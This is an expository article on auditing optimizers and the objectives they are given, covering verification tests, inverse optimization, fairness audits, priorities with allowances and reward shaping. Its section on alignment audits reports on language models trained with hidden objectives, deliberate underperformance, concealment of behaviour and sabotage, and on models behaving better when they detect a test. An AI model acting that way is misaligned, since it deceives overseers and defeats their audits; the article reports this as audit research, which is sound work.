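The quickest test requires the written objective and one answer that people prefer to the optimizer's. The computer scientist Andrew Ng explains it with a spam filter in the lecture slides *Advice for applying Machine Learning*. One method, logistic regression, misclassifies 2% of spam and 2% of legitimate mail, which is too much legitimate mail to lose. Another, a support vector machine, misclassifies 10% of spam but only 0.01% of legitimate mail. The developer prefers the second result but wants to use logistic regression because it is faster.

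Logistic regression maximizes a formula J. The developer computes J for the settings that logistic regression found and for the other method's settings. If the other method's settings score higher, the optimizer has failed to maximize J. If they score lower, J ranks the worse filter above the better one, and the developer should change the objective. Ng (2022) calls this the Optimization Verification test in *Machine Learning Yearning*.

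In the example of A and B, suppose people prefer 5:5 to the 6:4 that the solver returned. If the weights in the code are 1:1, 5:5 scores 3.219 and 6:4 scores 3.178, so the solver is at fault. The objective is at fault if the weights are 3:2, because 6:4 then scores 8.15 and 5:5 scores only 8.05.

The test can miss a second fault. Ng's slides describe logistic regression in the second case as having "succeeded at maximizing" J, but the comparison shows only that it beat one alternative. Suppose the code contains weights of 3:2 by mistake and the solver returns 6.5:3.5. This scores 8.12, more than 5:5, so the test indicates that the objective is at fault. But 6:4 scores 8.15, so the solver also failed to find the maximum. If the solver had returned 7:3, it would have scored 8.03, less than 5:5. The test would then have indicated a fault in the solver and missed the mistake in the weights.

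### Working backwards to the weights

Chan and colleagues define *inverse optimization* as finding an objective, constraints or both that make given decisions exactly or approximately optimal. An auditor can use it to find the effective weights, often as a range.

Suppose a mobile clinic makes a visits a week to the north of a region and b to the south, on average. The objective is w_N a + w_S b, with stated weights of 1:1. Three resources limit the visits:

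- fuel: a + 2b ≤ 20
- staff hours: 5a + 4b ≤ 52
- medicine: 2a + b ≤ 19

The solver returns 8 visits to the north and 3 to the south. This plan uses all the staff hours and medicine but leaves fuel over. It is optimal only if the value of a visit to each district equals the value of the scarce resources it uses. If s is the value of a staff hour and m that of a box of medicine, then

$$w_N = 5s + 2m, \qquad w_S = 4s + m, \qquad s, m \ge 0.$$

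If only staff hours have value, the north has 1.25 times the weight of the south, and if only medicine has value, it has 2 times the weight. If both have value, the ratio is in between, so the plan is optimal whenever the north has between 1.25 and 2 times the weight of the south. The stated ratio is outside this range, and the exact optimum under it is 4 visits to the north and 8 to the south.

*Trade-off preservation in inverse multi-objective convex optimization* (2017) describes the same kind of calculation for curved objectives and constraints. It also describes an earlier method by Iyengar and Kang that finds the weights closest to a given set among all those that fit. If an auditor uses the stated weights as the given set, the method gives the smallest change in weights that would explain the answer. For the clinic, this is a 25% increase in the north's weight.

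Accepting approximate optimality widens the range of possible weight ratios. The clinic's plan totals 11 visits, and the best possible total is 12, a gap of 9.1%. If the plan only has to be within 5% of the best, the ratio can be anything from 1.10 to 2.86. At 10%, the range includes 1:1, so the auditor no longer detects the distortion. An auditor who adopts the solver's own tolerance may therefore miss the error the audit is meant to find.

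Researchers usually apply inverse optimization to people, assuming that the planner is nearly optimal and inferring the goals. *Inferring Parameters Through Inverse Multiobjective Optimization* (2018) describes a study that inferred the weights of several medical criteria from a cancer treatment plan. The inferred weights led to clinically acceptable treatments. In an audit of an optimizer, the goals are taken as given and the planner is tested. The calculation can't show which assumption is right. For example, the clinic's plan would give the same range of 1.25 to 2 if someone had typed 1.5:1 into an exact solver.

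Inconsistent decisions cause a further problem. Suppose the clinic's solver returns 8 northern and 3 southern visits in half of all weeks, and 0 northern and 10 southern in the others. The second plan is optimal only if the north has at most half the weight of the south, so no weights make both plans optimal. If we fix the south's weight at 1 and choose the north's to minimize the two plans' combined shortfall from the best total, every value from 0.5 to 1.25 does equally well. These are exactly the weights that make 4 northern and 8 southern visits optimal, though the solver never returned that plan. The stated ratio of 1:1 falls within this range, so the solver would appear to be following its instructions.

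Kitaoka (2026), in *Outperformance Inverse Optimization*, calls weights derived from imperfect decisions in this way "compromise weights". Kitaoka instead looks for weights whose best answer is better than the observed one on every term. This suits decisions that waste something, such as the 3:3 split with four units left over. It does not help with the clinic, where no permitted plan is better for both districts than either of the two plans.

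*Pooled Inverse Optimization* handles scatter by estimating one underlying decision from repeated observations. With K observations and errors of typical size σ, the estimate is on average within 2σ/√K of the true decision, or a fifth of σ for 100 observations. Pooling removes errors that cancel out, but if the solver returns 8 and 3 every week, the distortion remains.

### Inferring a language model's reward

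Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, infer reward weights from what a language model writes. They trained models with up to 8 billion parameters to avoid toxic language, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. They then compared answers from before and after training and inferred which features of a text the training had rewarded. Their method assumes that a trained model's answer beats the original's with probability

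$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha\,\theta^{\top}\Delta\phi}},$$

where Δφ is the difference between the two answers' features, θ is the vector of weights, and α sets how reliably the better answer wins. The result is a probability distribution over θ instead of a single estimate, which shows how uncertain the weights are.

The distribution narrowed over five rounds of data. As a check, the researchers retrained the original model with the inferred reward. With the reward inferred from only one round of data, the model learned to avoid toxic words by writing repetitive or broken-off text. From the second round on, toxicity fell about as much as with the true reward.

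The formula treats the training algorithm's mistakes as random slips, which are most likely when two answers are almost equally good. If training consistently neglected one feature, the method would give that feature a lower weight and could become more certain of that weight with every round. Armstrong and Mindermann point out the same weakness in work on people, where consistent mistakes mislead any method that expects random ones. Bou and colleagues used a single training algorithm, PPO, for both the audited models and the check, so their experiments can't separate PPO's effects from those of the reward. One could train a second model on the same reward with a different algorithm and compare the inferred weights, but that remains a proposal.

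### Experiments on the optimizer

An auditor who can rerun the optimizer can get more direct evidence from experiments than from past decisions. The table lists the main experiments and whether researchers have used them.

| Experiment | Points to the optimizer if | Points to the objective if | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solve small cases exactly | The usual answers differ from the exact ones in a consistent direction | The exact answers are just as unwelcome | Used for power plants and translation |
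| Change the solver, seed or search budget | The balance between terms changes | The balance stays the same | Used for power plants and self-driving cars |
| Rename or reorder the people | The outcome follows a name or position | The outcome follows people's circumstances | Used for school places and kidney exchange |
| Multiply the whole objective by a constant | The answer changes | – | Used once, in a fairness audit that had another purpose |
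| Raise one stated weight | The response differs from that of the exact optimum | The response matches it | Researchers have changed weights, but a comparison with the exact optimum is mostly a proposal |
| Report the shortfall of each term | Some terms regularly lose more than others | No term falls short, but people dislike the result | Used in research on power plants; a proposal for routine audits |

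An exact tie can produce several of the results in the second column, so the auditor should also check whether other answers have the same total.

Small cases can be misleading because they are easier to solve. A solver with a one-minute limit may finish every small case and run out of time on every large one, so an audit of the small cases would find no fault with it. The auditor can shorten the time limit on small cases, so that the solver stops at a gap similar to the one on large cases, and check whether the distortion grows with the size of the problem.

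Running the optimizer with different seeds separates random error from consistent error. Suppose A receives 5.8 units on average over 20 runs, with a standard deviation of 0.6, when the correct amount is 5. The standard error of the average is 0.6/√20, or 0.13. The average is therefore about six standard errors too high, and chance is an implausible explanation. Chance could plausibly explain an average of 5.1, which is less than one standard error too high. This test works only if the seed affects the answer, which it did not in the kidney exchange experiments.

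Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, apply this idea to language models. They usually collected at least 30 answers to each question and split the error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

Bias is the distance between the average answer and the right one, and variance measures the scatter around the average. If the right split is 5:5 and a solver returns 6:4 three times and 4:6 once, A's share is wrong by one unit every time, so the mean squared error is 1. A's average share is 5.5, which gives a squared bias of 0.25 and a variance of 0.75. Three quarters of the mean squared error is random, but A still gets half a unit too much on average, so an audit should report the size of the bias as well as the proportion of the error it accounts for.

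In these tests of models from 2025, errors were more random when the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Averaging several answers from one model reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers but left the bias unchanged. Larger reasoning budgets improved accuracy and, for every model except Claude Sonnet 4, slightly reduced the random share of the error.

The bias can come from either source. Hägele and colleagues write it as

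$$\text{bias} = \text{bias}_{\text{mesa}} + \text{bias}_{\text{spec}},$$

where the first part is the model's average departure from the training objective and the second is the training objective's departure from what people intended. They did not measure the two parts separately, because they believed that the objectives in their tasks were essentially right. In one experiment, they had full control of the objective. They trained small models to imitate an optimizer that minimizes a simple quadratic function, so any consistent error had to come from the imitation. Larger models reduced this consistent error faster than the random part.

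A test that varies the search budget needs more than two settings, because a distortion may not shrink steadily as the budget grows. The changes in New England plant owners' earnings, for example, did not. An auditor who compares only a short run with a slightly longer one could see the distortion grow, shrink or stay the same by accident. Testing a series of budgets that ends with the exact optimum avoids this problem. Agreement between two solvers is only weak evidence that they found the optimum, since both may serve the easiest cases first. If they disagree, at least one has missed the optimum or there is a tie.

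Reordering can also miss unequal treatment. It would have cleared the solvers in the school example, which left out the twins in every order.

To judge how a solver responds to a higher weight, the auditor needs to know the correct response. Under the logarithmic objective, doubling A's weight should move the split from 5:5 to about 6.7:3.3. A solver that moves only from 6:4 to 6.2:3.8 has raised A's effective weight from 1.5 to 1.63 times B's instead of doubling it. In the clinic, raising the north's weight from 1 to 1.2 should change nothing, while raising it from 1.2 to 1.3 should double the northern visits from 4 to 8. An unchanged plan is therefore a fault only after the second increase. For the same reason, the GDPO experiment, in which lower weights on brevity had little effect, could not show whether training had ignored the weights.

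The shortfall of each term shows at once what the total hides. For the clinic, the report would look like this:

| | Exact optimum | Returned plan | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits to the north | 4 | 8 | +100% |
| Visits to the south | 8 | 3 | −63% |
| Total | 12 | 11 | −8% |

If the auditor can't find the exact optimum, they can check how much each term varies among answers at least as good as the returned one. Among clinic plans with at least 11 visits, the north can receive from 2 to 8 visits. The solver returned the plan that gives the north the most. One such result may be due to chance, but the same result in most weeks would suggest a distortion. This check is also a proposal, and finding each range takes two more optimizations, which may be as hard as the original problem.

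### How many draws are enough

Some optimizers choose people at random, as the LEGACY method does for citizens' assemblies. An auditor can run such a method many times and look for people it never selects. If someone's chance in each draw is p, the probability that N independent draws all miss that person is (1 − p)^N. Setting this to 1% gives

$$p = 1 - 0.01^{1/N} \approx \frac{\ln 100}{N} \approx \frac{4.6}{N}.$$

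If a person never appears in N draws, we can be 99% confident that their chance is below about 4.6/N. After 1,000 draws, the limit is 0.46%. Large gaps take few draws to detect. In the assembly with 1,727 volunteers, a fair lottery could have given everyone at least a 2.6% chance, and about 180 draws without a given person are enough to show that theirs is lower. Showing that it is below 0.03%, as LEGACY's lowest chance was, takes about 15,000 draws.

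The rule applies to someone the auditor picks before the draws. An auditor who searches a long list for names that never appear will also find people who were merely unlucky. To cover all m people at once, the auditor must replace 4.6 with ln(100m), which is 12.1 for 1,727 people. Ruling out the fair lottery's 2.6% then takes about 460 draws.

The draws must also be independent. A solver run 1,000 times with the same settings may return the same answer each time, which amounts to one draw. A person who never appears has not necessarily been treated unfairly, because the quotas may leave them only a tiny chance. The auditor should compare the limit with the best chance the rules allow.

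### Audits that stop too early

An audit that looks for the worst-treated group is itself an optimization, and it can stop short of the answer. Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues give an example in *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026). They searched US census data for groups with unusually good or bad outcomes, using the measure

$$P(S)\,\bigl|\,P(\text{accepted}) - P(\text{accepted} \mid S)\,\bigr|,$$

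where P(S) is the group's share of the population. If half of all people are accepted but only 20% of a group that makes up 5% of the population, the measure is 0.05 × 0.3, or 0.015. One dataset with 12 personal attributes contained 56 million possible groups, such as white women over 60. Kearns and colleagues had earlier proved that no fast method can solve this kind of audit in general.

Their audit tool, GerryFair, therefore uses a heuristic. Němeček and colleagues compared it with an integer programming solver that had up to 10,000 seconds per search. Both looked for *linear* groups, which consist of everyone whose weighted attributes add up to more than some threshold. The solver consistently found groups with notably more unfairness than GerryFair did. It had an advantage in some runs because it started from GerryFair's answer, but it improved on those answers, which shows that GerryFair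 had stopped too early.

Such an audit can't overstate the worst unfairness in the data, because any group it finds is really there. It can only err by missing a worse group and declaring a system fair when it isn't, which Němeček and colleagues warn GerryFair might do. A heuristic that gives no upper bound on the unfairness therefore can't justify a pass. A solver that reports a bound can lead to three verdicts. If the fairness limit is 0.010, a group at 0.015 proves a violation. If the worst group found is at 0.008, the system passes when the bound is 0.009, but the result is inconclusive when the bound is 0.014.

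The solver did not find the best linear groups within its time limit either. On the full datasets, its best result was typically within 2% of its final value after a few minutes, but a search can level off before reaching the maximum. For simpler groups, defined by combinations such as "female and white", the solver proved that it had found the worst one.

The same study contains an accidental test of the optimizer. The researchers ran each search with two objectives and proved that the second equals the first divided by P(accepted) × P(rejected), which is the same for every group. Both objectives therefore have the same worst groups. The results agreed for the simpler groups, where the solver finished, but differed for linear groups because the solver ran out of time. Multiplying an objective by a constant should never change the best answer, so apart from ties, any change must come from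 the optimizer. However, an optimizer can pass this test and still be at fault. GRPO, for example, would pass and still change the balance between prompts.

The measure can miss large disparities affecting small groups. A group that makes up 1% of the population and is never accepted scores only 0.01 × 0.5, or 0.005, which falls within a limit of 0.010. A longer search would not reveal this problem, because the audit's objective causes it.

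### What alignment audits measure

*Alignment auditing* means investigating AI systems for hidden or unintended behaviour. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 exercise in which three of four teams discovered that researchers had trained a model to pursue a hidden objective of exploiting flaws in its reward. In another exercise, auditors without access to the models' internals could not identify which models were deliberately underperforming.

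Language models now do much of this work. Anthropic released its auditing tool Petri in October 2025. In Petri, an auditor model invents a scenario, plays the user and simulates software tools. A judge model then scores the conversation for behaviour such as deception. Anthropic says it has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*).

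These tools measure what a model does but not why. A model that flatters users would get the same scores whether it does so because the reward favoured flattery or because flattery was easier to learn than the other things that were rewarded.

The published results also keep the optimizer fixed. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) tested each model on 181 scenarios, once with each of two auditor models. All models used their default sampling settings, and those from Anthropic and OpenAI ran without extended reasoning. With one run per auditor and one setting per model, the results can't show whether a model would misbehave in the same scenario every time or only occasionally, or whether more reasoning would have changed the result.

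Petri 2.0 made its scenarios more realistic by placing opportunities for misconduct later in the conversation, among ordinary material. Several models then took fewer drastic steps on their own initiative, but when the developers read the conversations, they found that some models had missed or ignored the opportunities. A lower score can therefore reflect a less thorough search rather than better goals.

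AuditBench comes closer to varying the optimizer. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret preference for Russia's interests. They taught each model its behaviour through either example conversations or documents describing it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess. An AI investigator had to name the behaviour within ten guesses. Its success rate, averaged over the tools it could use, was 51.3% for the easiest combination of training methods and 22.2% for the hardest.

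This shows that the training method affects whether an audit finds a behaviour, but the methods differed in their data and objectives as well as their algorithms, so the result does not show whether training distorts stated weights. The researchers also trained the behaviours in on purpose, so they had no need to ask whether the optimizer or the objective caused them.

AI investigators are approximate optimizers too, and extra evidence can make them worse. The AuditBench investigator named the right behaviour in 35.5% of runs with only a chat interface, but in 30.9% when it also had summaries of Petri conversations. With the summaries, it found excessive deference to users more often (41 of 64 runs, up from 17) but an unusual concern for animal welfare less often (37, down from 60), partly because it relied on the summaries instead of exploring for itself. *ANCHOR* (2026), which tests whether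 AI agents help with catastrophic misuse, warns that auditors who refuse to play a malicious user, or play one badly, underestimate risk.

Alignment audits can be useful without identifying causes. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report that a person working with an automated auditor identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and did not flag two harmless ones. A developer who finds such a model can hold back its release before knowing what caused the behavior. But the cause matters for the repair, since a new reward won't fix a fault in the training algorithm.

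None of these audits varies the optimizer while keeping the objective the same. A modest test would repeat each scenario at several temperatures and reasoning budgets. Petri 3.0 may make this easier, because Anthropic has separated the auditor and the target model so that users can adjust each independently. Running all 181 scenarios with both auditors, three reasoning budgets and 30 repeats would take 32,580 conversations per model instead of 362, so researchers would probably choose a small set of scenarios. A model that reasons for longer may also be more likely to notice that it is in a test and behave better for that reason, so the results would need careful interpretation.

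Such an audit would test only how the model generates its answers. To find out whether a behaviour came from the reward or the training algorithm, developers would have to train again with the same reward and a different algorithm, as Tang and colleagues did with their self-driving planner. Retraining a frontier model would be very expensive, but developers could get an early warning from small models trained on the same rewards.

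## Ways to protect every term or group

Once an audit traces a distortion to the optimizer, the obvious remedy is to search longer. When that is too slow or expensive, developers have three other general options. These concern the single answer that people receive, whereas lotteries and dependent rounding equalize chances or averages.

| Remedy | What it guarantees | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Choose an answer that is reasonably good for every group | Each group gets a certain share of the best it could have had | The share can be very small |
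| Set minimum levels or an order of priority | No protected term falls below its limit | The limits act as new weights |
| Give the optimizer a different objective | Nothing in general, only good results in tests | Someone has to adjust it whenever the optimizer changes |

### A guaranteed share for everyone

An optimality gap limits the loss in the total. *Simultaneous approximation* limits the loss for every group, or under each of many objectives, at once. For example, an answer might give each group at least half of what it would get if the optimizer served that group alone.

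The idea comes from research on computer networks. *Fairness in routing and load balancing* (Kleinberg, Rabani and Tardos, 2001) developed the first approximation algorithms for choosing the paths that connections take as well as dividing bandwidth fairly among them. Earlier work mostly addressed the easier problem of dividing bandwidth when the paths are given. It used *max-min fairness*, under which no connection can gain bandwidth without reducing the bandwidth of one that has the same amount or less.

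Buchbinder and Naor, in *Improved Bounds for Online Routing and Packing Via a Primal-Dual Approach*, also credit them with a more general test. The test sorts a solution's allocations from smallest to largest and requires the smallest to be at least 1/γ times the smallest in any other possible solution, the second smallest at least 1/γ times the second smallest, and so on. A solution that passes is close to both the fairest solution and the one with the largest total.

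In *Simultaneous Optimization via Approximate Majorization for Concave Profits or Convex Costs*, Goel and Meyerson (2004) use a weaker test, which compares sums. In an example with constraints from their paper, three users share a link with a capacity of 6 units. A second link has a capacity of 3, and the first user's traffic crosses it twice while the second user's crosses it once, so 2x₁ + x₂ ≤ 3.

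| Allocation | Smallest amount | Two smallest together | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 4 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| 0, 3, 3 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| 0.75, 1.5, 3.75 | 0.75 | 2.25 | 6 |

No allocation is best in every column, but the third reaches at least 75% of the best possible value in each. Under the stricter test, the highest achievable level is only 60%, with the allocation 0.6, 1.8, 3.6.

If x₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest amount, Goel and Meyerson's condition is

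$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} x_{(i)} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\alpha}\sum_{i=1}^{k} y_{(i)} \qquad \text{for every } k \text{ and every possible allocation } y .$$

In the example, α is 4/3. They prove that an allocation that meets this condition also reaches at least 1/α of the optimum for every objective that treats users alike, never falls when someone gets more, has no increasing returns, and is zero when nobody gets anything. The sum of the square roots of the amounts is one such objective. A network operator can therefore use this allocation without choosing among these objectives. The guarantee doesn't cover an objective that gives one user three times the weight of another, because such an objective doesn't treat users alike.

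When allocations can be averaged, some common share is always possible. With n users, averaging the n allocations that are best for k = 1, 2 and so on up to n gives at least 1/n of the best possible sum for every k. Choosing the allocations more carefully reduces the number needed. Suppose the highest possible average per user is 1,000 times the most that the worst-off user could get. Then, however many users there are, ten allocations are enough to include one within a factor of 2 of the best for each k, so their average reaches at least a twentieth of every best possible sum. *Majorized Bayesian Persuasion and Fair Selection* (2024) points out that the ratio, 1,000 in this example, can grow exponentially with the number of users, in which case the guarantee is again only about 1/n. For linear problems, Goel and Meyerson also give a linear program that finds the smallest possible α.

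No comparable guarantee exists for quantities to be minimized, such as distances. Suppose two villages 1 km apart have 5,000 customers each, one more customer lives 100 km from both, and a company can open two depots. To minimize the longest distance from any customer to the nearest depot, it puts one depot in a village and one next to the remote customer. The longest distance is then 1 km, but the total is 5,000 km. To minimize the total, it puts a depot in each village, which reduces the total to 100 km but leaves the remote customer 100 km away. Every choice is at least 50 times worse than necessary on one of the two measures. A third depot would solve the problem, and Goel and Meyerson show that exceeding the budget can restore a good guarantee in general.

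Another way to protect every term or group is to keep several answers. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (2026) describes small sets of language models in which, for any choice of weights, at least one model comes within a fixed tolerance of the best. Such sets can grow quickly. *Provably Small Portfolios for Multiobjective Optimization with Application to Subsidized Facility Location* (2025) discusses a construction in which halving the permitted error for N objectives multiplies the number of answers by 2^N. Keeping several answers also helps only if different people can have different ones.

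### When max-min fairness fails a group

Ahmadi, Beyhaghi and colleagues (2022) first published a guarantee for named groups in *Setting Fair Incentives to Maximize Improvement*, and Naggita (2026) gives it again in *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives*. A training school offers a limited number of projects at different skill levels. Each student takes the nearest project above their current level and rises to that level, or drops out if no project is within reach. Adding a project can do harm, because students who would have reached a more distant project take the closer one instead.

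If there are g groups and at least g projects, and all students can climb equally far, some choice of projects gives every group at least

$$\frac{1}{16\,g^3}$$

of the most it could gain if the school planned for that group alone. This is 0.8% for two groups and 0.2% for three. The proof constructs such a choice and loses value in three places. Dividing the projects among the groups costs a factor of up to g, removing projects until each group's are far apart costs a factor of 4, and moving projects that interfere with another group's costs a factor of 4g².

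Nobody knows whether a better general guarantee is possible, but none can exceed 1/g. For example, suppose two groups have one student each, at levels 0 and 0.5, and both can climb by 1. Any project that lifts the first student by more than 0.5 limits the second student's gain to at most 0.5. The formula describes the worst case, and a particular school can often do much better. With few groups, an efficient algorithm finds the best common share.

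The usual max-min rule, which maximizes the smallest group's gain, can do badly on this measure. In Naggita's example, with numbers filled in, each group has 100 students, every student can climb by 1, and the school can offer five projects. Group A has one student at each level from 1 to 100. Group B has 20 students at each of 100.75, 101.75, 102.75, 103.75 and 104.75.

| Projects | Gain for A | Share of A's best | Gain for B | Share of B's best |
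|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels 97 to 101 (max-min) | 5 | 100% | 5 | 5% |
| Two for A, three for B | 2 | 40% | 60 | 60% |

Each project can help only one student in A, so A can gain at most 5. The max-min rule therefore uses all five projects for A, and B benefits only because 20 of its students can rise from 100.75 to 101. The rule compares absolute gains and doesn't account for how much more B could have gained.

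Giving each group its own ideal projects can fail too. Suppose group A's students are at levels 1, 3 and 5, and group B's are at 1.99, 3.99 and 5.99. The ideal projects for A are at 2, 4 and 6, but every student in B stops at one of these after climbing only 0.01, so B gets 1% of its best possible climb.

The guarantee disappears if students differ in how far they can climb. If two students start at the same level and one can climb by only 0.01, any project within that student's reach also limits the other's climb to 0.01. Even where the guarantee holds, it barely constrains effective weights, since one group may get all of its best outcome and another less than 1%. But it rules out a complete loss for any group, which an optimality gap does not.

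### Minimum levels and priorities

A minimum level turns part of a term into a constraint, such as "safety must score at least 99". Even if it stops early, an exact solver then rejects any answer below that level, apart from small numerical tolerances. Any safety above the minimum still depends on the weights and the search.

If people can rank their values but can't say how much each is worth, the optimizer can optimize the terms in order of priority. The formula for travel plans did this by putting strong preferences first, weak ones second and cost last. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) identifies a condition under which no single numerical reward can express such priorities and an ordered list of rewards is needed.

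A strict order can turn on trivial differences. In an example from *Leximax Approximations and Representative Cohort Selection* (2022), a rule that puts the worst-off group first must choose between giving two groups 0 and 1 and giving them 0.01 each. It chooses 0.01 each, although an error of 0.01 in the estimates would be enough to make the other answer the right one. The usual solution is an allowance, often called *slack*, for how much of a more important term the optimizer may give up. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines the options that remain after term i as

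$$\Pi_{i+1} = \Bigl\{\pi \in \Pi_i : \max_{\pi' \in \Pi_i} J_i(\pi') - J_i(\pi) \le \varepsilon_i \Bigr\},$$

where Π_i is the set of options still available, J_i(π) is the score of option π on term i, and ε_i is the allowance. The allowance can also be a percentage, as in the method that Galhotra, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2019) propose in *Lexicographically Ordered Multi-Objective Clustering*.

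People often find an allowance easier to state than a weight. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a traveller who accepts a trip up to 20% slower than the fastest. But an allowance implies a weight. Suppose a self-driving car can score at most 100 for safety, and giving up x² points of safety gains it 20x points of comfort. If the allowance is ε points of safety, x is √ε and comfort is 20√ε. At that point, comfort rises at a rate of 10/√ε per point of safety given up, so a weighted sum leads to the same plan if safety has a weight of 10/√ε and comfort has a weight of 1.

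| Allowance | Safety | Comfort | Implied weight of safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | No finite weight |
| 1 | 99 | 20 | 10 |
| 4 | 96 | 40 | 5 |
| 25 | 75 | 100 | 2 |

This hidden weight depends on the situation. If better suspension doubles the comfort available at each level of safety, an allowance of 1 implies a weight of 20 instead of 10, even though nobody's priorities have changed.

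The solver's error also changes the weight. If the first search stops short of the best safety score, at 99, subtracting the allowance of 1 from that score lets safety fall to 98, which implies a weight of only 7.1. Measuring the allowance from the solver's proven upper bound avoids this, provided the allowance is at least as large as the remaining gap. If the second search also stops early, the whole loss falls on comfort, because the constraint protects safety. A fixed order therefore tends to shift the optimizer's errors onto the least important terms.

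*Solving Multi-Objective MDP with Lexicographic Preference* (2017) cites a proof that a problem with minimum levels can be rewritten as a sequence of problems with priorities and allowances. But minimum levels and allowances behave differently when the best possible score changes. If snow lowers the best possible safety score to 98, a minimum of 99 rules out every plan, while an allowance of 1 permits a score of 97. If a safer car raises the best score to 110, the same minimum lets the planner give up 11 points, while the allowance still permits a loss of only 1.

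The theory is less helpful for planners that make a sequence of decisions. According to *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, one well-known algorithm is guaranteed to work only with allowances that are usually too small to express what users want. Other researchers have ignored those limits and still found the algorithm useful, but the guarantee no longer applies.

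### Changing the objective to suit the optimizer

Compensation means giving a limited optimizer a different objective so that its results serve the original one better. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, examined this for agents that learn from rewards. They distinguish the designer's goal from the reward that the agent pursues and look for the reward

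$$R^* = \underset{R}{\arg\max}\; \mathbb{E}\bigl[\,U(h) \mid \text{a limited agent pursues } R\,\bigr],$$

where h is everything that happens to the agent and U is the designer's measure of success. Finding R\* is the *optimal reward problem*. The designer's own reward is one of the candidates, so the best candidate can't do worse by the designer's measure under the conditions used to choose it.

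In one experiment, a simulated bird searched for worms in three short corridors. Whenever it ate a worm, a new one appeared at the end of one of the other two corridors. The bird could see a worm only when standing on it, and it didn't remember which corridors it had already checked. The designer's goal was to maximize the number of worms eaten. Sorg and colleagues added a bonus for novelty:

$$R = \beta_E \cdot [\text{just ate}] + \beta_c\left(1 - \frac{1}{c}\right),$$

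where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same place. They simulated many combinations of the two weights and kept the best.

| Agent | Weight on eating | Weight on novelty | Worms per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 0 | 0 | 6.0 |
| Designer's reward | 1 | 0 | 0.0086 |
| Tuned reward | 0.147 | 0.989 | 74.5 |
| Agent that remembers where it has looked | – | – | 115.3 |

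The bird ate far fewer worms with the designer's reward than it would have by moving at random. It reached 65% of what the agent with a memory achieved when the reward put almost seven times as much weight on novelty as on eating.

In another experiment, the bird could always see the worm but planned only a limited number of steps ahead. The tuned reward helped at intermediate planning depths, sometimes as much as planning at least two more steps ahead would have. With five possible actions, two extra steps multiply the number of possible plans by 25, so the tuned reward can save a lot of computation. At a depth of 8, the bird could plan all the way to the worm from anywhere, and the designer's reward was already optimal.

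The main objection to compensation is that the new weights suit only one optimizer and one search budget. Suppose a solver always gives A 1.5 times its stated weight relative to B, so that weights of 1:1 produce a 6:4 split. Entering 2:3 instead produces 5:5. If a faster computer later lets the solver find the exact optimum, the same weights will produce 4:6, which favors B. Anyone who reads the code will also think that the company gives B priority. Developers who use such weights should therefore record the original ones separately, along with the solver version and time limit they were adjusted for.

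A reward tuned to compensate for an agent's limitations can still work when the environment changes. Sorg and colleagues tuned rewards for a bird in two environments, where its model of the world was inaccurate in different ways. In both, the best reward discouraged the bird from entering places it couldn't predict. In the second environment, the bird got 78.2 worms per 1,000 steps with the reward tuned for the first, 80.6 with the reward tuned for the second, and 33.5 with the designer's reward. However, the bird and its limitations were the same in both environments.

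Changing the agent can matter more, as Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) show for language models in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* A reward model that scores two answers 0.50 and 0.51 may rank them correctly but give training little to work with. They prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to

$$V^{-1/3},$$

where V is the average variance of the rewards among answers that the model is likely to write. If V is 1,000 times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer. A perfectly accurate reward model can therefore produce slower progress than a less accurate one that separates likely answers more clearly. In experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, training on a substitute reward sometimes gave better results than training on the true reward. Razin and colleagues also prove that a reward that works well for one language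 model can have very low variance for another.

An added reward can also become the agent's main goal. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes the "noisy TV problem", in which an agent with a bonus for unfamiliar situations stays near a source of random change instead of pursuing its task. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, a similar bonus led agents to seek out danger.

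*Reward shaping* can avoid this problem with bonuses that cancel out over a whole run. Each situation s gets a number Φ(s), and a move from s to s′ earns a bonus of Φ(s′) − Φ(s). If Φ is zero at the start and the end, the bonuses add up to zero whatever the agent does in between. In the earlier maintenance example, skipping maintenance brings a benefit of 10 at once and a harm of 15 at step 20. If a neglected machine has a Φ of −15, skipping maintenance also earns an immediate bonus of −15, which a bonus of +15 cancels when the harm occurs. A planner that searches ten steps ahead then calculates a total of −5 for skipping, so it does the maintenance. A planner that searches all 20 steps gets −5 with or without the bonuses, so they cause no error when the search improves. Someone still has to know about the later harm to choose Φ.

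Retuning can also be automatic. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Lewis and Singh, 2010) presents a method that adjusts the reward while the agent is running. This could help when conditions change, but it makes the current weights an even less reliable guide to the designer's priorities.

### When to leave a distortion alone

Correcting a distortion isn't always worthwhile. If the objective includes everything people care about, the harm from a distortion is exactly the amount by which the total falls short of the optimum. One of the New England schedules, for example, cost only $398 more than the optimum. By the objective's standard, a grid operator shouldn't spend more than $398 to find a better schedule for that day.

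A plant owner who lost money under such a schedule would disagree, but on the basis of a value the objective leaves out, such as equal treatment of owners. Tightening the tolerance protects such a value only by accident. It is better to add the value to the problem, for example as a minimum level, or to protect it separately, as better pricing rules do.

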